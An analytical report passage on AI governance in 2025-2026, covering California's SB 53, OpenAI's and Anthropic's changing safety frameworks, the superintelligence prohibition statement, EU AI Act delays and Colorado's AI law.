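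- **Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer, large or small, has to publish basic facts about its models, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- **Incident reports.** Developers have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.
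- **Whistleblowers.** Employees who report serious dangers get legal protection from retaliation.

"Catastrophic" means that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of the computing power used in training.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer can train and sell a model of any size, as fast as it likes, if it publishes the required documents and keeps to them. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had made another bill with binding limits unattractive. He then convened a group of experts whose report strongly emphasized transparency, and in July Wiener rewrote SB 53 to reflect it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI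 Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the aim was to gather evidence for future regulation first, "without freezing a technology" that many people consider economically and scientifically important.

There is a good practical case for this order. Legislators who wanted to limit development would have had to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and how to measure them, and in 2025 even the developers' own tests were unreliable. The drawback is that the evidence comes from the companies under scrutiny. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that developers publish their reports, whereas the EU's AI Act requires disclosures to regulators. Outsiders can therefore criticize a developer's reasoning, but only the version it chose to publish.

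Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in early September, while repeating that it would have preferred a federal law. The bill's official sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose members include Google, Amazon, Apple and Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, but got a small part of what it had requested, since California may accept an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents in place of its own. Meta called the signed law a positive step. The argument was much milder than the one over SB 1047, probably because the large developers already published most of what SB 53 requires.

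The law imposes no duties on companies that only use AI. It may help them a little, since a hospital choosing between two models can now read how each developer assessed the risks.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

SB 53 makes large developers follow their own frameworks, so a promise to stop training under certain conditions becomes enforceable, at least until the company rewrites it. OpenAI rewrote its framework on April 15, 2025, several months before the law passed.

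OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four risk levels of 2023 with two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It reaches "Critical" if it opens up an unprecedented new route to such harm. OpenAI promised not to release a High model until its safeguards were sufficient. A Critical model would also need safeguards during development, which OpenAI had not yet specified. It promised to "halt further development" until it had.

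The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, OpenAI specified a speed at which it would stop. A model would be Critical if it let the company make a generation's worth of progress, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and keep up that pace for several months. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also be Critical, even before any such acceleration.

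OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its own safeguard requirements in an area where another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

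Suppose a rival sells a model that will help anyone make a known pathogen. A terrorist can use that model, so strict safeguards on an equally capable OpenAI model prevent few attacks, while they inconvenience biologists who use it for legitimate work. This argument for loosening safeguards is much weaker if the danger is that a model will escape human control. If each unguarded model has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, adding a second raises the total risk from 10 percent to 19 percent (1 − 0.9²). OpenAI's condition about overall risk ought to rule out loosening its safeguards in such a case, but OpenAI would decide whether the condition was met.

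The clause makes part of OpenAI's promise conditional on what other developers do. If every developer adopted it and kept to it, none could be the first to loosen its safeguards. But if a single developer without such a policy weakened its safeguards, the others could lower theirs to just above its level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 also allowed for lower safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, although the company had written in 2023 that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own.

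Coggins, Saeri and colleagues make a broader objection in the title of their 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. The framework's decision procedure gives this view some support. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership can reject them. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions. Still, a company that uses the adjustment clause has to say so publicly, which it would not have to do if it quietly interpreted its rules more loosely.

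### A call to prohibit superintelligence

The year's most prominent demand about speed again came from outside the companies. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signers want the prohibition to last until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

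In its 2023 letter, the institute had asked for a six-month pause that would have affected the very next model. The new prohibition had no end date, but it applied only to a kind of system that did not yet exist, and the signers were happy for companies to keep building AI tools for medicine, energy and education. A deployer could have supported it without giving up any product it was using. The line is hard to draw, though, because developers hope to reach superintelligence by improving the same general-purpose models they sell. The statement was too short to define when an improved chatbot would fall under the prohibition.

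No one knew how to meet the first condition in 2025, so in practice the rule would have been a ban for an unknown number of years. Stuart Russell, one of the signatories, described it more mildly as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

The signers were politically mixed. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists two well-known Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, according to the Future of Life Institute.

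The institute also published a poll of American adults, in which 64 percent agreed that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the unregulated development of advanced AI. The 5 percent figure does not support Tegmark's conclusion that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", because people who did not endorse unregulated development may be undecided or may object to something other than a race. The 64 percent figure is a better measure of opposition to a race.

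Almost nobody at the frontier developers signed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, according to the count of current staff in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

| Developer | Signers among current staff |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6, none from the leadership |
| Google DeepMind | 5, none from the leadership |
| OpenAI | 4, none from the leadership |
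| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | none |
| Z.ai | its chief executive, Peng Zhang |

Futurism listed Altman, Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, among those who had not signed. Musk had not signed either, although he had signed the 2023 letter, before xAI had released a model. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, observed that OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind were pursuing the technology that the signers wanted to prohibit.

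Fifteen signatures is a tiny number for three companies with thousands of employees. It probably understates the concern inside them, because signing meant publicly calling for a ban on one's employer's main project, and an employee could have shared the worry but thought a prohibition unworkable. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed a statement with a milder request the following July. Peng Zhang is the exception. His company, a Chinese developer of open models, was behind the American leaders, so a prohibition would have hurt it less than them, but the same was true of DeepSeek and Alibaba, where nobody signed.

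Two weeks later, on November 6, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. The company wrote that safety research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI approached recursive self-improvement. It also suggested that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race.

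OpenAI raised the possibility of a slowdown across the whole field but did not say who would decide on it or what measurement would start it, even though its own framework had contained such a measurement since April. It was firmer about deployment, writing that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. That rule would still have let a developer build such a system and study it in the laboratory, whereas the signers of the October statement wanted to stop such systems from being built.

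OpenAI made a more definite request about the AI of 2025, for its customers as well as itself. It wrote that most developers and almost all deployments of existing technology should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and certainly not a "50-state patchwork". OpenAI did not seem to think the harder decision was close. It expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

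## 2025: what companies that deploy AI asked for

In July 2025, executives at European companies urged the European Commission to propose a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", on the EU's AI Act before its main obligations took effect. They did not ask any developer to train models more slowly. The EU AI Champions Initiative published their open letter, titled "Stop the Clock". The initiative is a coalition of more than 110 organizations, led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, that aims to get European industry to adopt AI faster.

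### The two-year clock-stop

The signers wanted to postpone the duties due to apply from August 2026 to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applications, marks exams or assesses loans. They also wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, due only a month after the letter, because the code of practice explaining how to meet them had not yet appeared. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation that made it hard for industry "to deploy AI at the scale required by global competition". The two years would give companies time to prepare and legislators time to simplify the rules further.

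The initiative had 46 signers when The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) appeared, and its own list later grew to 58. Most signers run companies that use AI or build products on it, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, the bank BNP Paribas, the supermarket chain Carrefour, the sugar producer Südzucker and the jigsaw puzzle maker Ravensburger. But the signers also include Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French company that trains general-purpose models, and the heads of Black Forest Labs and ElevenLabs, which train image and voice models.

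The European executives wanted the rules delayed so that technical standards and companies could catch up. Someone could consistently have signed both their letter and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked AI labs to wait for rules and auditors to catch up, because slower frontier development would also have given the standard-setters more time.

The request to delay the duties on general-purpose models is odd for a deployer to make, because those duties fall on developers and deployers benefit from what developers must disclose. The delay would have spared Mistral the work, but Lufthansa would have waited two more years for information about its own suppliers' products. Deployers may have feared that the duties would lead developers to withhold models from Europe, or they may have signed a joint text without weighing every clause.

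The European Commission refused at once. At its *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesman Thomas Regnier said there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the deadlines were in the legislation. He also mentioned a "simplification omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, planned for later in the year. Legislators could use the omnibus to change the deadlines, so a delay was still possible.

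Civil society groups opposed any delay. In the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi, they argued that industry already had heavy influence over the drafting of the standards and the code of practice, which made it especially regrettable that parts of industry were citing late standards as a reason for delay. This complaint is fair against the large technology companies that help set the standards, but it has less force against a puzzle maker, which has to comply with standards that others write and may finish late.

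### Siemens and SAP wanted more than a delay

Two of Europe's largest industrial software companies did not sign. Siemens Energy did, but it is a separate company from Siemens. Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that he had refused to sign a letter asking for a pause because it did not go far enough. osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants* reports that he saw no point in pausing only to apply the same law, or a stricter one, later, and that he wanted legislators to rewrite it in the meantime. It is not quite clear which letter he meant, since Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* links his refusal to an appeal involving Google and Meta.

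Busch's complaints were mostly about data. He called the EU's Data Act, which governs how companies share and handle data, "toxic" for digital business models, and said Europe had data it could not yet use. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, warned against copying America's enormous spending on data centers. He said he had not seen any customer's AI project held up by a lack of computing capacity.

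Both men named obstacles to using existing AI, and a better model would not remove a legal barrier to using factory data. If they were right, slower frontier development might have hurt their customers less than one would expect from the developers' sales pitches. But neither drew that conclusion, and SAP and Siemens both sell software that improves as models do.

The two companies joined a broader appeal in May 2026, while negotiators were still working on the amendments. In Ericsson's *Europe's Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens asked for rules that act as "agile guardrails rather than rigid, detailed requirements". They complained that Europe was still debating regulation more than three years after ChatGPT, while others had moved on to putting AI into robots and other physical systems. According to heise online's *Wake-up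 call from industry*, Germany's TÜV Association, which represents testing and inspection companies, objected to replacing uniform rules with separate ones for each industry, predicting gaps and a new patchwork of rules. Its members would presumably do much of the testing under the uniform rules, but the prediction is still plausible.

### What the omnibus changed

The Commission proposed its amendments on November 19, 2025. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* explains that the new deadline for systems such as recruitment and credit-scoring software would have depended on the standards. Companies would have had to comply six months after the Commission confirmed that the supporting measures were ready, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest. If the standards were finished less than six months before that final deadline, companies would have had less time to work with them, or none if they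 were finished after it. Companies could not have known in advance when the six months would begin.

Parliament and the member states preferred certainty, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final law has fixed dates instead. Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law entered into force on July 27, six days before the duties it postponed would have applied.

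Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the old and new dates, so readers can see how much of the July 2025 request succeeded.

| Duties | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
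| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | unchanged | none |

Companies that sell or use high-risk AI systems asked for a two-year delay and got 12 to 16 months. Developers of general-purpose models got no delay, although the EU's AI Office could not enforce their duties until August 2026 anyway. The EU therefore kept its rules on models on schedule and postponed many of its rules on uses. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he leaned the other way, toward judging AI by where people use it.

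The letter was probably not decisive. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its recitals, which give the official reasons for the law, that delays in preparing standards and establishing national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Several governments had raised the same concern. The standards would have been late even if companies such as Carrefour had not signed the letter, and rules are hard to enforce before there is agreement on what counts as compliance.

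Some of the smaller changes match deployers' complaints more closely. The Act had required every company using AI to ensure its staff understood it well enough, but companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own EU safety law. Busch had complained about this kind of overlap.

Legislators also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, after a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. A provider breaks it by selling a system designed to make such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images. For example, an advertising agency that makes ordinary posters with a badly safeguarded image generator does not break the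 ban, but the company that sold it the generator does.

### Who should answer for a biased hiring tool

Duties are harder to divide when ordinary use causes unintended harm. Suppose an employer in Denver buys software that ranks older job applicants lower than equally qualified younger ones. The employer cannot inspect the software, and the company that built it has never seen the applicants. If the product runs on a frontier model, the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it for hiring.

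Colorado was the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on such cases. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The act gave both developers and deployers a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. Under the law, a developer is whoever makes the decision system, which is usually a software company and only sometimes a frontier developer.

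The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, had concerns about parts of the Act but did not oppose it as a whole. In a presentation to a state task force, BSA (2024) praised its focus on high-risk uses, its separation of developers from deployers, and even its compulsory impact assessments and risk management programs. The group worried that unclear roles would make the Act cover many companies that did not develop high-risk systems. That December, BSA proposed adding a rule that a deployer is responsible only for "the risk the entity introduces" and for information under its control.

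The idea is reasonable up to a point, because a company can't be expected to fix a problem it can't see. But some risks come from the combination of a product and how a customer uses it. Suppose the ranking software is fair on the national sample its maker tested, but the employer's ordinary cutoff score excludes most older applicants in Denver. Each company can reasonably say that the other introduced the risk. If a rule divides responsibility in advance, either the courts will settle cases like this one or nobody will.

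Smaller deployers wanted Colorado's AI Act to apply to other companies. Within weeks of the signing, the state's leaders promised to focus the law on developers of high-risk systems rather than small companies that use AI inside software they have bought, but over the next two years they failed to agree on how. In May 2025 Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the Act, told legislators to fix it or delay it (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). That bill failed. A special session in August also ended without a compromise, so the legislature postponed the Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Governor Jared Polis was concerned about the costs to businesses and to state and local governments, which also deploy AI.

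### Colorado starts again

On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 Act, which never took effect. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. It is due to apply from January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The comparison below draws on Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* and Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*.

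| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessing risk** | Impact assessments and risk management programs | No such duty |
| **What the developer discloses** | Foreseeable and harmful uses, training data, limitations and known discrimination risks; it also had to report newly discovered risks to the attorney general within 90 days | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, instructions for human oversight |
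| **What the deployer discloses** | Public summaries of risks, among other things | Within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, an explanation of it and of the tool's role |
| **Answering for harm** | Joint and several liability | Each company according to its share of the fault |

A rejected applicant will also be able to ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Legislators removed most of the work that companies would have had to do before using a tool, but added work after someone is rejected. This probably suits an employer that rejects few people with AI's help. For one that rejects thousands a week, answering each of them may cost more than an annual assessment would have.

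Suppose the Denver applicant wins $100,000, and a court finds the employer 70 percent at fault and the software company 30 percent. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full amount from either company, which then has to recover the other's share. Under the new rule, the employer owes $70,000 and the software company $30,000, so if the employer has gone bankrupt, the applicant gets only $30,000.

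Under the new law, developers are liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. If an employer builds a ranking tool on a general-purpose model that nobody sold for hiring, the frontier developer that made the model would presumably have a good defense, leaving the employer responsible. The company closest to the decision is often the right one to hold responsible, but it may also know the least about why the model behaved as it did.

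Craig Albright, BSA's head of US government relations, complained in *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026) that the replacement bill would broaden the law's scope, disrupt existing contracts and introduce an untested system of liability. The next day, in a letter to legislators, BSA asked for a duty of care combined with specific compliance steps, and for each company to answer only for risks within its control. Software companies were, in effect, asking the state to keep something like the 2024 Act's approach, which it was abandoning.

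This is probably because a company can budget for an assessment, and having done one helps its defense, whereas a judge decides its share of fault later. Contracts are also restricted. According to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, neither side can use a contract to protect itself from discrimination liability that arises solely from its own actions. Without this rule, a large software company could require a small customer to cover its losses. SB 1047 would have protected customers of frontier developers in a similar way.

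Enforcement will be fairly gentle at first. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem if it can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Individuals get no new right to sue, though they can still sue under existing discrimination law. The argument over who does what was still going in July 2026, when BSA was sending the attorney general its views on the detailed regulations.

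### What companies told the White House

In early 2025, companies, associations and individuals sent the White House requests for its AI Action Plan. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analyzed all 10,068 published comments. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify the full set and closely read 45 of the comments themselves, 16 of them from large technology companies.

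The model labeled each comment "Big Tech", "Small Tech" or "Civil Society" and matched it with up to two of six worldviews. For example, "accelerationists" want speed and few rules, "responsible AI advocates" emphasize fairness and accountability, and "safety advocates" worry about catastrophic risks. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed about 99 percent of the time on the type of organization and about 85 percent on worldview, though both could have made the same mistakes. After the researchers discarded 485 comments as off-topic, unserious or vague, 16 remained from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society.

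Those groups do not separate developers from deployers. Salesforce and Uber count as Big Tech alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. JPMorgan Chase, Johnson & Johnson and PepsiCo count as Civil Society, along with universities, campaigners and thousands of private citizens. Because the statistics cannot show what deployers wanted, the evidence for that comes from the close reading.

Carvão and colleagues found that the large technology companies were divided. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon wanted speed, and OpenAI and Meta pressed for federal law to override state laws. Companies that mainly sell technology to other businesses, such as IBM and Microsoft, wrote more about trust, documentation and standards. IBM asked for "clear differentiations between obligations for developers and deployers" and for controls on the riskiest uses. Workday and ServiceNow, whose software helps companies manage staff and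 routine work, supported a voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

The three companies from outside the technology industry wrote mostly about using AI well. Johnson & Johnson wanted voluntary standards for health care and results that matter to patients. PepsiCo emphasized training workers and protecting their autonomy. JPMorgan Chase pointed to its own risk controls and asked for standards that many parties would help write. Three multinationals are a tiny sample, and they can afford risk departments that a restaurant or a small clinic cannot.

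Enterprise vendors had a commercial reason to build trust, because a bank that doubts a product will not buy it. They also preferred voluntary measures. BSA had accepted compulsory assessments in Colorado, presumably because the state had already passed the law, but it asked the federal government for voluntary accountability and a single national standard. Carvão is a former IBM executive, which may have made him sympathetic to IBM's case, though he and his colleagues do note that such firms avoid binding oversight.

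Anthropic was the main exception among developers. It wanted the government to be able to require tests of models for national security risks. But it was also planning for rapid growth, because it expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. The comments closest to demanding a slowdown were among 463 in the Civil Society group that offered no detailed policy. Many of these commenters objected to the use of copyrighted work or feared for jobs, and some wanted a halt to further development.

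### What executives said about regulation

NTT DATA, an IT services firm, surveyed 2,300 senior executives and other decision-makers worldwide for a report it published in February 2025. It asked whether they prioritized innovation or responsibility, which covered safety, sustainability, ethics and inclusivity. About a third chose innovation, a third chose responsibility, and a third rated them equally, according to CIO Dive. More than four in five said that unclear government rules on generative AI were holding back investment.

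An executive who calls the rules unclear might want them repealed, or might want a regulator to finish writing them. The other results suggest that some of the trouble was inside the companies themselves. ITPro's *Tech leaders worry AI innovation is outpacing governance* reports that 72 percent of the executives had no company policy for responsible AI use, and that two-thirds said their employees lacked the skills to work with AI effectively. Nine in ten worried about security, but only a quarter of the chief information security officers said they had a robust system for governing AI.

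NTT DATA sells help with adopting technology and recommended that companies build responsibility into AI from the start. It therefore had good reason to ask about gaps it could fill, though this doesn't make the numbers false.

Neither CIO Dive nor ITPro reports that executives were asked whether developers should slow down frontier models. An executive who put responsibility first may have been thinking about a biased chatbot or the electricity bill, and could still have wanted the next model as soon as possible. The European letter, the argument in Colorado and the submissions to Washington are good evidence that many deployers wanted later, clearer or more flexible rules. But they do not show whether a company would have preferred a better model sooner or a better-tested one a year later, and hardly any developer offered that choice in 2025. Deployers began to address slowing development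 more directly in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed a slower pace.

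## January to June 2026: from stopping alone to slowing together

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said publicly that they would like AI to advance more slowly, but neither offered to slow down. A month later Anthropic withdrew its promise to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards were not ready, and in June it proposed that the leading developers find a way to slow down together.

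### Four executives at Davos

Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, interviewed Hassabis and Amodei on stage at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. In the Forum's transcript, Hassabis says that a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could adapt properly, but that this would require coordination. He thought AI with the full range of human abilities was five to ten years away. Amodei thought it might take only one or two years, or a little longer, and said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. If Amodei's forecast was right, keeping to that timeline would have meant delaying the technology by at least three years, compared with the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November.

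Beddoes told Amodei that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that he couldn't, because America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, and compared the trade to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because doing so made money for Boeing. Without the chips, he said, the only competition left would be "between me and Demis", and he was confident they could work that out. His account of the competition left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Ending the chip sales would also put much of the immediate cost on suppliers such as Nvidia.

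Beddoes also interviewed Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, a bank with about 500 uses for AI. The transcript (World Economic Forum, 2026) is less dramatic than Fortune's headline, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (Fore, 2026). Dimon feared civil unrest if companies replaced two million truck drivers at once, and wanted them to phase in the change. When Beddoes asked whether he wanted the government to forbid mass layoffs at his bank, he said "we would agree" if that was necessary to save society. When she asked again, he said no, and suggested local incentives for companies to retrain people and slow the job losses.

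Dimon was talking about how fast employers replace workers. He said of AI itself, "you're not gonna slow it down". He justified adopting it much as Amodei justified building it, on the grounds that competitors and other countries would go ahead anyway. But a bank has more room to act alone, because it can buy each new model on the day of release and still retrain its staff before cutting any jobs.

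Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, wanted technology companies to be held responsible for harm. Angelo (2026), in *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector*, reports that he called for changes to Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Quartz, Benioff complained that if a language model coached a child into suicide, the company behind it would not be responsible. He was too certain about this, because the law covers content that somebody else provides, and a court could decide that a chatbot's own words do not qualify.

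Benioff also told an interviewer that "there has to be some regulation" of AI (Cawley, 2026, *Salesforce CEO*). Salesforce sells mainly to businesses, so makers of consumer chatbots would probably bear most of the cost of what he wanted. But he had criticized Section 230 since 2019, before those chatbots existed. Liability might make companies test models for longer, but he did not ask anyone to train them more slowly. Even a halt to frontier training would not have satisfied him or Dimon, because the chatbots Benioff objected to were already on sale and employers could replace some workers with existing models.

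### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop alone

In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training until the necessary safeguards were ready. It also separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its existing protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Many stronger measures, including security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, became recommendations that Anthropic would not commit to following alone.

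Anthropic now has to delay on its own only if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. A model is highly capable if it could greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in a sensitive field. For AI research, Anthropic's working test is whether the model could compress two years of progress, at the average speed of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

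A second commitment to delay applies when competitors are close but careful. The table lists both commitments and the case neither covers.

| When Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
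| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

If Anthropic were nine months ahead and needed a year to finish its safeguards, it would stop, but only until its lead no longer seemed significant, perhaps after six months. It could then resume with the safeguards half finished. The 2023 rule would have required it to wait the full year.

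Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Slashdot's summary of the interview, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, adds that Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Kaplan as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". In the policy, Anthropic argued that a lone pause could even make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

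The argument against stopping alone assumes that a careful lab's presence makes its rivals safer. Suppose a careful lab's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless lab's model has a 10 percent chance, and the two risks are independent. If both labs carry on, the total risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8 percent. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 10 percent. Carrying on would be safer only if the careful lab's research and influence cut its rival's risk from 10 percent to about 8 percent or less. Anthropic may have that much influence, but it is hard to measure, and competition from Anthropic could also make a rival hurry.

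In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, say their first reaction was negative. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. They also thought a real pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to act. If Anthropic instead released a model and published a report admitting that the risks were too high, the report would get much less attention.

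They also argue that Anthropic's reasoning should have led it to campaign harder for regulation. If being careful alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is rules for everyone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, thought sufficient regulation was unlikely, which is a fair reason not to rely on it but a weak reason to lobby less for it.

Williams and Freund eventually came to a more positive view, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and partly because the 2024 policy already contained an exception for careless rivals. They thought openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the exception. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force the company into very expensive precautions or a pause.

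Even so, the new version differs from the old one in more than frankness. Anthropic used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it could relax, whereas now it has to stop only if there is evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Labs know little about one another's unreleased models, so the evidence will often be unclear, in which case Anthropic may continue.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report explaining why it considers the risks of its models justified. The report also covers models Anthropic uses only internally if they pose significant additional risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals.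 It still decides what to redact from the reports, and it has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. By July 8, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

The change probably made the supply of new models more predictable for customers, since Anthropic now had fewer reasons to stop development. A hospital or bank that had chosen Claude because of the old promise lost that assurance, but the safeguards on the models it was already using stayed in place.

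### The same retreat at other companies

In July the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still got the best grade of the nine companies, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

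Seven outside reviewers had graded the companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents. Five companies also completed a questionnaire, but Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against extreme risks. It chose several reviewers who share its concerns, including Stuart Russell, who signed both of its appeals. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own controls.

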